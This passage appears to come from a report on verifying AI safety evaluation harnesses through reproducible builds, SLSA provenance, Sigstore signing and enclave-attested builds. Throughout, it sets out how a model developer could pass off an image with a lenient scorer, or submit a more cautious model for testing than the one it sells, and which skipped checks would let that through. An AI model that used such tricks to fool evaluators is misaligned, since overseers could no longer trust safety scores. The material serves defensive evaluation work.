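Only four rebuilt images had the same contents in every file. The missing originals are a warning for evaluators too, because a digest in a Dockerfile identifies a base image but doesn't keep it online. Whoever publishes refusal-eval should also store the base image and the Python packages.

The two studies measure different things, and a Dockerfile can do well in one and badly in the other:

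| Dockerfile | Two builds in a row | Rebuilt two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | Different digests | Different digests and packages |
| Timestamps, logs and caches fixed, versions floating | Same digest | Different digest and packages |
| Versions pinned, timestamps not fixed | Different digests | Different digest, same packages |
| Everything fixed | Same digest | Same digest, if the inputs are still available |

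Some of the 239 Dockerfiles that matched in Solarin's test probably had floating versions and would fail after a month. An auditor who rebuilds refusal-eval on its release day faces roughly the conditions Solarin tested, but a regulator who questions a score two years later faces the conditions Malka and colleagues tested.

Neither sample consists of evaluation harnesses, and few of the developers in either were trying to get matching digests. The studies therefore show that reproducibility rarely happens by accident, but provide little evidence of how often deliberate attempts succeed. Malka and colleagues used an automatic Dockerfile checker to test whether common good practice helps. Following its rules explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages had changed version. One reason may be that a rule such as "pin versions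 in pip" covers the packages a developer names but not their dependencies. Dockerfiles written by specialists lasted somewhat better. Of 121 for Docker's official images, 106 (88%) still built.

### What Debian and Nix have achieved

Debian has reached much higher rates through deliberate effort. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks a new package from the next release if an independent rebuild doesn't match, and blocks an update that makes an existing package less reproducible. Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions. At about that time, rebuilds had matched for over 98% of packages on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

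An older figure for Debian comes from a different test, in which Reproducible Builds built the packages of Debian 13 twice in its own system, under varying conditions, and got matching results for 96.9% of them. Such a test shows that a package can be reproducible, but it doesn't check the file that users download. The newer service tries to recreate those files, using a record of the exact tools used to build each one. According to the project's May report, only this kind of comparison can reveal that someone has tampered with the official build servers.

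*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports on rebuilding 709,816 packages from Nix, a package manager with its own large software collection. The packages came from 17 snapshots of that collection, taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% matched the original bit for bit, depending on the snapshot; more recent snapshots tended to have higher rates. About 15% of the mismatches came from dates written into the output. Packages up to seven years old did far better than Docker images less than two years old, but partly because the researchers downloaded each package's tools and source code from Nix's official store, where nothing had gone missing.

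These rates are per package. At 98%, an image with 200 typical Debian packages would contain about four that nobody had reproduced. Two builds of the image can still have the same digest, because Docker copies the compiled packages without rebuilding them. Two people who get the same D from refusal-eval's Dockerfile have therefore shown that they assembled the same packages. They have to rely on Debian's rebuilds to trace those packages back to source code.

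### Nix, Guix and StageX in place of Dockerfiles

A Dockerfile lets each instruction download and use anything from the network, so the developer has to control these inputs by hand. Nix and Guix, a similar system, instead use a recipe that names all of a package's inputs, and they run the build in a sandbox where nothing else is available. Both can export the finished image in the standard container format, which Docker can run.

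StageX is a Linux distribution for reproducible builds that keeps the Dockerfile format. Each package is a container image, which developers copy from by digest. The build downloads source code and checks its hash in one step, then compiles it in another with the network switched off. Two maintainers must build every package on different hardware and get the same result before they sign it. In *Reproducible builds made easy*, Brousseau explains why Turnkey moved to StageX. The company first used Debian containers, which required its engineers to archive, hash and sign hundreds of package files for every project.

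The comparison below draws on Brousseau and on StageX's own comparison with other distributions. Turnkey helps to fund StageX, so neither source is neutral.

| Approach | How it fixes the inputs | Packages that match bit for bit | Drawback for a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile on Debian | The developer pins each one | Over 98% | Easy to overlook an input |
| Nix | The recipe names every input | 69–91% (2017–2023) | Unfamiliar language; one key signs the ready-made packages |
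| Guix | As in Nix | About 90–95% | Unfamiliar language; any one authorised committer can change a package |
| StageX | Digest of every package image | 100%, as a condition of entry | Only about 478 packages |

For refusal-eval, the choice probably depends on whether the image includes the inference server. A harness that calls a model in another enclave needs little more than Python and could run on StageX. If the image includes vLLM, the developer would have to package many libraries before using StageX, so a carefully pinned Dockerfile is a more realistic starting point.

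### GPU libraries that outsiders cannot rebuild

Inference servers usually run on NVIDIA's graphics processors and need its CUDA software. NVIDIA publishes some of the central libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, only in compiled form. pip downloads these libraries and the hashes in requirements.txt pin them, so everyone who builds refusal-eval from C gets the same CUDA files and the same D. They can confirm that NVIDIA released these files, but nobody outside the company can read their source code or rebuild them.

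Changing the build system doesn't solve the problem of closed binaries. Brousseau notes that Guix copies closed binaries such as firmware into its packages unchanged. StageX prohibits precompiled binaries at every stage, according to its documentation, so its packages exclude CUDA. Developers can at least avoid adding to the problem. One CUDA Dockerfile in Solarin's sample starts from NVIDIA's image by tag and then upgrades every system package to the latest version, so the open parts change over time too.

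Accidental flaws in the closed libraries are a greater worry than deliberate tampering. A developer who wants a better refusal rate can't alter a pinned NVIDIA file without changing D. NVIDIA could alter the file for everyone, but that would be a clumsy way to influence one test. An accidental flaw, however, could let a model's output take over the inference server and then the scorer next to it. The developer can reduce that risk by running the server in a separate image and enclave, so that the closed code never shares memory with the scorer. The auditor should also list each closed file and its hash, so that readers know which parts nobody has reviewed.

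PyTorch and vLLM are a different case because their source code is public. The developer of refusal-eval installs compiled copies of them only because building them takes hours. An auditor with enough time could build both from source, but the results would probably not match the published files at first, and somebody would have to track down the differences.

### Independent rebuilders

Suppose the developer of refusal-eval publishes D′, the image with the lenient scorer, and says that it came from commit C. The auditor, a university group and a rival laboratory each build C and get D, which exposes the substitution. This check works only if every build of C produces the same digest. Otherwise, the developer could claim that D′ differs from D only because of a timestamp.

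Several projects collect such results automatically. The program rebuilderd, which Debian's service runs on, watches a distribution's official packages and tries to recreate them. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system for Nix in which volunteers do the building. After each build, a program on the volunteer's machine hashes the output, signs the hash together with the identity of the recipe, and sends both to a shared server. An experimental version has collected more than 150,000 reports. Because one server stores all the reports, its operator could hide some, but would need a volunteer's key to forge one. Debian (2026) also offers repro-threshold, which adds threshold checks to apt. With a threshold of two out of three, for example, a computer would install a package only if at least two of three chosen rebuilders had reported the same hash.

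No comparable service monitors evaluation harnesses, so an evaluator has to recruit rebuilders and publish the commit, the build command, and copies of the inputs with their digests. People without access to the source can't take part, which is one reason to use attested builds, in which an enclave's hardware certifies the build.

Rebuilders are less independent than they look if they all start from the same files. Let p be the chance that an attacker controls any one rebuilder, n the number of rebuilders, and q the chance that the attacker has tampered with an input they all use. If these events are independent, the chance that every rebuilder confirms a bad image is

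```
q + (1 − q) × pⁿ
```

With invented values of p = 5% and n = 3, the second term is about 0.01%. If q is 1%, the total is about 1%, and a hundred more rebuilders would hardly lower it. Three groups that build refusal-eval from the Dockerfile above share the base image, the compiled Python packages and the CUDA libraries. The Nix study has the same weakness because both the original builds and the repeats used tools from the official store. A compromised compiler there could have put the same backdoor into both, and the results would have matched.

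Rebuilders can lower q by building the same image in different ways. One could build the base image's Debian packages from source instead of downloading them, and another could compile PyTorch. The compiler is the hardest input to replace, because compiling a new one requires an existing one. Guix and StageX avoid depending on an existing compiler by starting from a few hundred bytes of machine code, small enough for a person to check, and using them to build a series of increasingly capable compilers. Even this can't remove a backdoor in the reviewed source, because every faithful rebuild will include it.

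The rebuilders should also repeat the rebuild later. The developer who noticed the problem with grep proposed rebuilding even successful packages at growing intervals, to catch inputs that change slowly. For refusal-eval, a rebuild on the day of release and another a few months later would show whether a regulator could still obtain D from commit C.

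## Signed provenance with in-toto and SLSA

To rebuild image D from commit C, an outsider needs the source code, all the original inputs and time, and many outsiders lack at least one of these. They can instead use provenance, a signed record in which whoever built an image states what went into it. Suppose a hosted build service, B, builds refusal-eval and signs a record that it made D from C. An outsider who trusts B no longer has to take the developer's word for this, and a computer can check the record in seconds.

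Two open specifications define how such records work. in-toto provides a general format for signed statements about software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") specifies what a provenance record should contain and sets levels for how hard it must be to forge. SLSA recommends in-toto's format for these records.

### Signed statements and plain signatures

Ordinary code signing signs a file or its hash directly. According to SLSA's *Software attestations*, such a signature conveys one fact, which the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand. A signature on D could mean that the developer released it or that the auditor approved it, and someone who wants to express both needs two sets of keys. A signed statement spells out the meaning, so the signature only has to show who made the statement.

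in-toto and SLSA call these statements attestations, which invites confusion with hardware attestation. B signs its provenance when it builds the image, perhaps months before any chip signs M, and on a machine with no enclave.

Provenance also differs from a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that these lists help users find every program that contains a vulnerable library, but don't record the process behind a change or whether anyone reviewed it. The reviewed version of refusal-eval and the version with the lenient scorer would probably have identical lists, because they contain the same libraries.

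### Inside a provenance record

The outer layer of a record is an envelope, which holds the message and its signature. SLSA recommends the DSSE envelope format. The envelope should authenticate the message's type so an attacker can't pass off one kind of signed message as another.

Inside the envelope is the in-toto statement, which connects a claim to particular files. It lists the files as "subjects", each with a digest, and names the type of claim. The claim itself, called the predicate, is the innermost layer. For refusal-eval, a shortened record might look like this (angle brackets replace long addresses and hashes):

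```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refusal-eval", "digest": { "sha256": "<D>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA Provenance v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<container build from a workflow file>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "<refusal-eval repository>",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.0",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
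      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "<refusal-eval repository>@refs/tags/v1.0",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "<C>" } },
        { "uri": "<Python base image>",
          "digest": { "sha256": "<base digest>" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<build service B>" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "<run number>" }
    }
  }
}
```

SLSA defines the fields of the predicate, and each one lets a verifier check something different:

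| Field | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| subject | The record is about image D |
| predicateType | The claim is build provenance, not, say, a vulnerability scan |
| buildType | How to interpret the parameters below it |
| externalParameters | What the developer asked B to do |
| resolvedDependencies | Which exact commit and base image B fetched |
| builder.id | Which build service vouches for all of this |
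| metadata | Which run to look up in B's logs if something seems wrong |

In-toto's *Statement layer specification* makes names in the subject field optional and has files matched by digest alone. A record can list digests of one file from several hash functions, and a single match is enough. The verifier should therefore decide in advance which functions to accept. Otherwise an attacker might get a different file accepted by matching only a weak hash.

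The developer in this example asked B to build the tag v1.0, which B resolved to commit C. The commit therefore appears under the dependencies, while the parameters contain only the tag. A developer can later move a tag to another commit, so a verifier who checks only the parameters can't tell which code B used.

### The Build levels of SLSA 1.2

A record is only as reliable as the service that produces it. SLSA's Build track grades these services from L0 to L3:

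| Level | What it requires | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| L1 | A record of the build, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong commit | An edited or invented record |
| L2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | Changes to the image or record after the build | Interference during the build |
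| L3 | Builds can't influence one another, and build steps can't reach the signing key | Interference from other builds, even in the same project | Dishonest platform staff, malicious source code, compromised dependencies |

An attack in May 2026 showed how much depends on the difference between L2 and L3. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, through the project's own release process. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they did it:

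1. They proposed a change to the project's code from outside. A badly configured workflow on GitHub Actions, the build service TanStack used, ran their code with the main repository's privileges.
2. Their code planted altered packages in a cache that the release workflow later loaded.
3. During the release, the planted code searched the build machine's memory for the token that proved the workflow's identity. It used the token to publish the malicious packages with valid signatures.

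The resulting records correctly named the repository, the workflow and the builder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that the packages carried valid Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disagrees, because the provenance built into npm, the JavaScript package registry, reaches only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its top level, but its requirements support its position, since Level 3 explicitly rules out both poisoned caches and build steps that can reach signing secrets.

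The developer of refusal-eval could use the same trick deliberately. A second workflow in the same repository puts the lenient scorer in a shared cache, and the official workflow then loads it while building commit C. On an L2 service, the developer gets a signed record that connects C with D′. SLSA describes L2 as a level at which users trust each individual developer. An outsider wants to avoid relying on that trust in a safety evaluation, so an evaluator should insist on L3.

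Another weakness of L2 is that SLSA allows the service to copy the list of dependencies, where the commit usually appears, from the developer's own build steps. The developer can avoid this problem by requesting the build by commit instead of by tag, because the service itself must then record commit C as a parameter. At L3 the service must generate or verify every field, although the list of dependencies may still be incomplete.

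Even L3 guarantees only that B correctly carried out the build steps it received. The developer can still write steps that download a finished image from their own server, and B will accurately record that the steps from commit C produced D′. The auditor therefore has to read the Dockerfile and the workflow file as carefully as the scorer's code.

Outsiders also have to trust the platform's administrators, who can interfere with builds and access its signing keys. That may be uncomfortable when the platform belongs to an AI company. Google, for example, sells a build service and develops its own models, so an evaluator testing a Google model might prefer a record from another provider. On GitHub Actions, developers reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so the evaluator also has to check who controls that workflow.

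Reaching L3 needn't be expensive for developers of ordinary container images. Google Cloud Build added support for L3 in 2022, and SLSA announced a free L3 generator for container images on GitHub Actions in February 2023.

### Hermetic and reproducible builds

SLSA 1.2 doesn't require reproducible or hermetic builds at any level. A hermetic build is roughly one that runs without network access. L3 only requires isolation from unwanted outside influence, so a build step may download anything as long as the build itself starts the download. For example, the Dockerfile for refusal-eval downloads its packages during the build and checks them against fixed hashes, which L3 allows even though the build isn't hermetic.

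The first draft of SLSA had a stricter top level, SLSA 4, which called for hermetic and reproducible builds, pinned dependencies, and a complete list of those dependencies in the record. SLSA dropped that level from version 1.0 and now mentions these requirements as ideas for a possible Build L4. It explains that hermetic builds would require substantial changes to the platform and to each build.

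SLSA distinguishes a build that gives the same output twice from one whose output two or more independent platforms have confirmed. It accepts the second kind as one way to meet its requirements, and provenance can come from a later rebuild. SLSA's stated reasons for not requiring independent confirmation are that some builds are hard to make reproducible, owners of closed code may refuse to share it with rebuilders, and rebuilders that all run the same build software may share its vulnerabilities. These objections are reasonable for a standard that has to suit all software, but they apply less to an evaluation harness, which is usually small and whose developer wants outsiders to believe the result.

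Version 1.2 is the current version of SLSA. It added a Source track, which covers how a commit came to be approved. A further addition, SLSA's *Build Environment track*, is a working draft that may still change or disappear. It addresses a gap in the Build track, which simply assumes that the build platform is trustworthy. The draft has its own levels:

- BuildEnv L1 requires signed provenance for the system image on which the build runs.
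- BuildEnv L2 adds signed measurements showing that the build machine started from the expected image. The cloud provider supplies these measurements and has to be trusted.
- BuildEnv L3 takes the measurements from hardware such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, which also protects the build against a compromised cloud administrator.

Even at BuildEnv L3, verifiers normally have to trust the part of the build service that starts each build, because it checks the hardware's report and supplies the instructions. Attested builds use the same hardware to further reduce the need for this trust.

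### Keyless signing with Sigstore

B needs a key to sign its records. A long-lived key is a burden, since somebody has to protect it for years and tell every verifier if it leaks. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to an identity. Developers call this keyless signing, although a key does exist for a few minutes. For refusal-eval it works as follows:

1. The release workflow obtains an identity token from the build service. This is a short signed message that identifies the workflow and its repository.
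2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the provenance record and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and the time.

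A verifier who checks the record two years later, long after the certificate has expired, can still accept the signature because the log shows that the program made it while the certificate was valid. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) describes the advantage for verifiers, who can rely on an identity at a recorded time instead of trusting a key indefinitely.

Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the certificate names both the identity and the organisation that confirmed it. Verifiers must check both, because anyone with an email account can get a certificate. A Sigstore signature means very little unless the signer is the expected workflow. Verifiers also rely on the confirming organisation, which could issue a false token, and on Sigstore itself. Five people from different companies and academic institutions hold the keys to Sigstore's root of trust.

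Short-lived certificates didn't prevent the TanStack attack, because the attackers used the stolen token immediately. The signing program has to run where the build steps can't reach its token or key, as L3 requires.

AI companies with private build systems may be unable to use Sigstore's public certificate authority, Fulcio, because it accepts tokens from only a limited set of identity providers (*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, 2026). A company can run its own copy of Fulcio, but it could then issue itself a certificate in any name. For a safety evaluation, it would be better to use a build service that the public Fulcio recognises or to have an independent organisation run the certificate authority.

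### Checking a record

Provenance protects nobody until someone checks it. A verifier who wants to know whether image D came from the reviewed commit should do the following:

1. Check the signature on the envelope, and check that the certificate was valid when the log recorded it.
2. Check that the signer may speak for the builder named in the record, and that this builder is on the verifier's own list of L3 services.
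3. Compare the digest in the record with D.
4. Check the predicate type and the build type.
5. Check that the repository is the official one.
6. Check that the commit is C.
7. Compare every external parameter with its expected value, and reject the record if it contains any unknown parameters.

Suppose the developer wants the verifier to accept D′, the image with the lenient scorer. Skipping almost any of these checks gives the developer a way to do it:

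| Skipped check | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Signature | Write a record by hand that connects D′ with C |
| Builder identity | Build D′ on a laptop, claim in the record that B built it from C, and sign with a personal certificate |
| Image digest | Attach the genuine record for D to D′ |
| Repository and commit | Have B build D′ from an altered copy of the repository |
| Commit only | Add the lenient scorer to the official repository and have B build it |
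| Parameters | Have B build C with a setting that switches to a more lenient scorer |

The build type matters because the same parameter can mean different things in different kinds of build. A verifier who ignores the type may approve a value that looks harmless but has another effect in that build.

The commit check needs special attention because SLSA's recommended comparisons cover only the builder, the repository, the build type and the external parameters. SLSA's threat model assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't change the official source code, and it explicitly excludes organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. Leaving out the commit makes sense for ordinary software, because users want next week's update to pass the same checks. In a safety evaluation, however, the developer is the possible attacker and controls the repository,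 so a standard SLSA policy would accept the lenient scorer as soon as the developer committed it.

The verifier also needs a reliable source for the expected values. SLSA allows the software's producer to supply them, or the verifier can accept the first version on trust and check later versions for changes. Neither option suits refusal-eval. If the developer supplies the expected commit, the outsider must again trust the developer, just as when the developer supplies the reference value for M. The auditor should instead publish C, together with the permitted builder and parameters. Anyone who doesn't want to repeat every check can rely on a verification summary, which is a signed statement from another verifier that the image passed.

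SLSA acknowledges that the TanStack packages would have passed most of these checks, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones. Requiring an L3 builder would have stopped them, but only if the verifier had correctly rated TanStack's build process at L2. Another clue was that the workflow runs that released the packages had ended in failure. The records don't include this result and standard verification tools don't check it, but a verifier can look it up using the run number in the record.

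A related mistake is to accept a signer's claims about facts it can't establish. SLSA lets build services add their own fields and gives the example of a field stating that somebody reviewed the code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes giving each source of evidence a profile of the facts it can establish and rejecting any claim outside that profile. Under such a rule, B's signature could establish that B built D from C, but the auditor's approval of C would need the auditor's own signature.

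### Provenance compared with rebuilding

Provenance is the builder's statement of how an artifact was produced. An outsider can confirm that the builder made the statement, but can't determine from the record alone whether it is true. With a reproducible build, anyone who has the source and the inputs can test the result by rebuilding it.

| | Signed provenance | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|
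| Whom the outsider trusts | The builder, its administrators and the signing service | Nobody else, if the outsider rebuilds; otherwise, at least one honest rebuilder |
| Work for the developer | Adopt an L3 build service | Remove every difference between builds and preserve the inputs |
| Work for the outsider | Seconds per image | Minutes to hours per image |
| Access to source code | Not needed to check the record | Needed |
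| A compromised builder | Can sign a valid record for a bad image | Produces an image that other rebuilders can't match |

Relying on one builder's record is the case where n is 1 in the previous section's formula for rebuilders, so the formula allows a rough comparison. With the same invented values, an attacker has about a 6% chance of getting a bad image accepted, compared with about 1% for three rebuilders. A professional build service is probably harder to compromise than the formula assumes, but it is also a more attractive target because one break-in can affect thousands of projects.

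Signed provenance and reproducible builds work well together. One stated purpose of SLSA's provenance record is to help others repeat the build by giving them the parameters and, ideally, the exact inputs. Repeating the build can then expose tampering that the record doesn't show. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild of a poisoned package would have given a different result if the build was reproducible.

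For refusal-eval, the developer could have B sign provenance for every image, including the many test versions that nobody outside will examine. Independent groups could then rebuild only the few images behind published scores. If the source has to stay secret, provenance may be all that most outsiders can get, and the choice of builder matters much more.

### Extending provenance to models and pipelines

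A record for image D doesn't cover the model under test. The loader in refusal-eval hashes the model's weights, but outsiders still need to know which model that hash belongs to. The developer can tell them by signing a statement that links the hash to the model's name and version. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that also oversees SLSA, runs a Model Signing project for this purpose.

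A signed claim about a model can be false, like any other testimony. A developer could sign the weights of an unusually cautious model under the name of its commercial product, submit them for testing, and sell a different model. The signature wouldn't prevent this, but it would leave evidence that the developer couldn't easily deny if someone later obtained the weights in use.

Large models are also slow to hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up roughly 6 GB. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take about ten minutes. Ordinary hash functions work through a file from start to finish, so adding processors doesn't help much. Like Tinfoil's tool, Sentry hashes the model in blocks and combines the results, but it uses a graphics processor to hash many blocks at once. This was up to 269 times faster than hashing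 on an ordinary processor. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so someone who receives a fine-tuned version of a model can confirm which layers are unchanged.

Sentry puts its hashes in Sigstore-signed in-toto statements, so a verifier can handle them much like a record for a container image. The signer and the verifier must split the weights and combine the hashes in the same way, or the same weights will give different digests. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever checks the model runs the checking software honestly. In a safety evaluation, the developer may own the machine that runs this software, so the check should run inside the enclave.

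A signature on the weights doesn't show how the developer made them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that follows a model from its training data through training and evaluation to deployment. Each step that changes the model has to leave an authenticated record, and enclaves protect the software that carries out the steps. A verifier can then check whether anyone skipped a step or ran the steps out of order. In an evaluation, these records could reveal that the developer fine-tuned the model again after the test, in which case the published refusal rate would describe an earlier version of the model.

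Atlas does not yet do this for a safety evaluation. Its two case studies involve fine-tuning small language models, and neither tests a model for dangerous behaviour. It also relies on a trusted "transparency service" to keep the reference values for models and data. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run these services. If the vendor of the model under test ran the service, outsiders would again depend on that vendor for the values they use to check its claims.

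## Building images inside an enclave

With signed provenance, outsiders still have to trust the build service and its administrators. An attested build removes most of that trust by running the build in an enclave, so that the hardware signs the link between source and output. The service can still refuse a build or stop it halfway, but it can't change what happens inside the enclave. *Attestable builds*, published in 2025 by four researchers from Cambridge and Linz, describes the design that several later systems build on.

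### The steps of an attested build

The enclave starts from a public build image, which contains an operating system, compilers, a sandbox and a small program that acts as an observer. For the invented harness refusal-eval, the build would go like this:

1. The host machine starts a fresh enclave from the build image, and the hardware measures that image.
2. The observer starts the sandbox inside the enclave.
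3. A program in the sandbox downloads commit C, including the build scripts. The download passes through the host, because the enclave has no network connection of its own.
4. The program hashes what it downloaded and sends the hash to the observer, which stores it. No code from the repository has run yet.
5. The build scripts run in the sandbox and produce image D.
6. The sandbox sends the digest of the image to the observer.
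7. The observer asks the hardware to sign a report that contains the measurement of the build image, the source hash and the output digest.
8. The developer publishes the report with the image, a transparency log records it, and the host destroys the enclave.

A verifier checks the hardware's signature and compares the three values with the expected ones. This takes seconds and doesn't require the source code.

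### Why the observer accepts only one source hash

The hardware protects the enclave from the host, but it doesn't protect programs inside the enclave from one another. A build script can run any code its author likes, so the observer has to treat the whole build as hostile.

Suppose the developer requests a build of C′, an unreviewed commit with the lenient scorer. Its build script produces image D′ and then sends the observer a second source hash, the hash of the reviewed commit C. If the observer accepted it, the hardware would sign a report attributing D′ to C. The observer therefore accepts a source hash only once, before any build script runs. The sandbox is just as necessary, because a script that escaped from it could overwrite the stored hash.

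The observer can safely accept the output digest from the untrusted build, because the recipient compares it with the actual image and a false digest would not match. As with signed provenance, the auditor still has to read the build scripts in C.

### What the prototype built and how long it took

The researchers built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and connected it to GitHub Actions. Developers typically need to change fewer than ten lines of their workflow file. To test hard cases, they chose five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, favouring ones that other packages depend on. They added the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and four smaller programs, and all of them built without changes to their source code.

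Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds on average. A build service can avoid this delay by starting some enclaves in advance. The table excludes start-up time, and its rows for single projects cover only the build step.

| What the prototype built | Ordinary server | Enclave | Enclave with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets together | 82 min | 94 min | 134 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
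| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| XZ Utils | 16 s | 15 s | 69 s |

The whole set took about 14% longer to build in the enclave. Some small projects built faster there, probably because the enclave keeps all files in memory. The hardened sandbox, gVisor, intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system. According to the paper's introduction, it adds up to 68% to build time, but the detailed timings include a larger increase. With gVisor, the whole set took 62% longer, and XZ Utils took more than four times as long.

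At the overall rates, a ten-minute build of refusal-eval would take about 12 minutes in the enclave, or 17 with the hardened sandbox, including start-up. These estimates are rough because none of the targets was a container image full of Python packages. An image with an inference server and its CUDA libraries would also need an enclave with a lot of memory.

### What the formal proof covers

The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They considered four kinds of attack: changing the source code, changing the build's output, changing the build image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. Tamarin found a successful attack of each kind when the model left out the relevant check, and none when the model included it.

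The proof assumes that the enclave and the transparency log work as intended. It covers only the messages between the parties, so a bug in the observer's code or a flaw in the sandbox could still break a real system. Some of the proved results are also modest. For example, the one about source code establishes little more than that code which passes the hash check has the expected hash. The proof is perhaps most useful as a list of checks a verifier must make. For refusal-eval, a verifier who checks D but not the measurement of the build image could accept a report from an altered builder.

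### What refusal-eval would gain

The developer would no longer need to remove every timestamp and log file from the image. One attested build connects C with D even if the next build of C gives a different digest. The source can also stay private because the report contains only its hash, although somebody still has to review the code.

Keeping the source private requires an extra step, because the host could otherwise copy it on its way into the enclave. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe their company's build system, in which the developer first requests a hardware attestation from a newly started enclave. The attestation also covers an encryption key that the enclave has just created. The developer sends the source only if the measurement in the attestation belongs to a known release of Kettle, and encrypts it so that only this enclave can read it.

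In exchange, everyone has to trust the hardware vendor and the physical security of the machine. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys from current chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone who has such a key can forge reports. If the developer of refusal-eval owned the build machine, it could sign a statement that D′ came from C without running a build. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat. A cloud provider could fill this role, unless it also develops the model under test.

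Chip makers can fix many other flaws. *Attestable builds* discusses BadRAM, a 2025 attack on AMD SEV-SNP that let an attacker run one image while the chip reported the measurement of another. The attacker couldn't falsify the firmware version in the report, so once AMD released a fix, verifiers could reject every report from older firmware. Developers then have to rebuild the affected images on repaired machines.

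Such a rebuild is awkward if the build isn't reproducible. Suppose a regulator relies on a refusal rate measured with image D, and a chip flaw later invalidates the build report for D. A new build of C gives a different digest, so the new report doesn't cover the image that produced the published score, and the evaluator would have to run the test again. With a reproducible build, the second enclave also produces D, and its report can replace the first one. Reproducibility is therefore still worth having for images behind important results.

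### Who built the build image?

An attested build shifts some of the required trust to the build image. If the compiler in that image has a backdoor, the hardware will still correctly attest that the image produced the backdoored program from C. A second attested build could show where the build image came from, but it would also depend on a trusted build image.

*Attestable builds* proposes to stop this regress by making the first image with a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible. Attested builds can then produce its successors. The prototype instead uses a build image that is a single file of almost 1.5 GB with the compilers already inside. It did compile the versions of Clang and the Linux kernel that Ubuntu 24.04 uses, two of the main components that an image built as proposed would need.

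In a 2024 post on AWS's community site, Automata Network used the term "attestable build" for a reproducible build that runs inside an enclave. According to Arko and Asad, Automata's design doesn't specify how a verifier gets a trustworthy measurement for the build image. Arko and Asad make Kettle's build image reproducible with StageX, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement. This is much more practical than making every project reproducible, because one build image can serve thousands of projects. The verifier still relies on the rebuild tools and on someone having read Kettle's source code.

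Kettle doesn't yet run the build in an inner sandbox. It writes a provenance record in SLSA's format and puts the record's hash in the hardware report. Arko and Asad say that build scripts can't reach the signing key, which stays in the processor. But a script that gained full control of the virtual machine might not need the key, because it could write a false record and have the processor sign a report containing that record's hash. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox and other barriers. Until then, an evaluator should be cautious about using Kettle for a harness whose build scripts nobody outside the company has read.

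The source hash can also be a weak point. Git, the system that most repositories use, normally identifies files and commits with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same hash. A developer could in principle show the auditor one such file and have the enclave build the other. Kettle records the hashes of both the commit and the file tree, and Arko and Asad argue that an attacker would have to match both. This seems to add little, because Git calculates both from the hashes of the individual files, so replacing a file with one that has the same hash leaves the tree hash unchanged and can leave the commit hash unchanged too. They also suggest hashing every source file again with a newer function, which would solve the problem.

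### One build on chips from several vendors

*Attestable builds* also proposes a way to avoid relying on any single chip maker. Enclaves on hardware from different vendors, such as Intel, AMD and Arm, run the same reproducible build. The verifier accepts the image only if every enclave reports the same digest.

If an attacker uses a backdoor in AMD's chips to sign a report that C produced D′, the Intel and Arm enclaves still report D, and the mismatch exposes the attack. The verifier needs only one honest vendor and doesn't have to know which one it is.

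The scheme also improves on ordinary rebuilding, where outsiders usually can't see what software the rebuilders ran or whether their processors share a flaw. It can't protect against a bad compiler or package that all the enclaves use. It would also require making refusal-eval fully reproducible, which is work that a single attested build avoids. The Arm machine would have to build the image for Intel and AMD processors.

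The scheme can expose a false digest as long as one vendor is honest, but it puts private source code at greater risk. Every enclave receives a copy of the source, so a single compromised vendor could leak it. A developer with a secret harness might therefore prefer fewer enclaves. The researchers ran the prototype only on Nitro, so they haven't yet tested the combined scheme.

### Logs of everything the build used

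A report that links C with D doesn't list the other files the build used. Later systems record more of the build using the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that can log a hash of each file that programs open or run.

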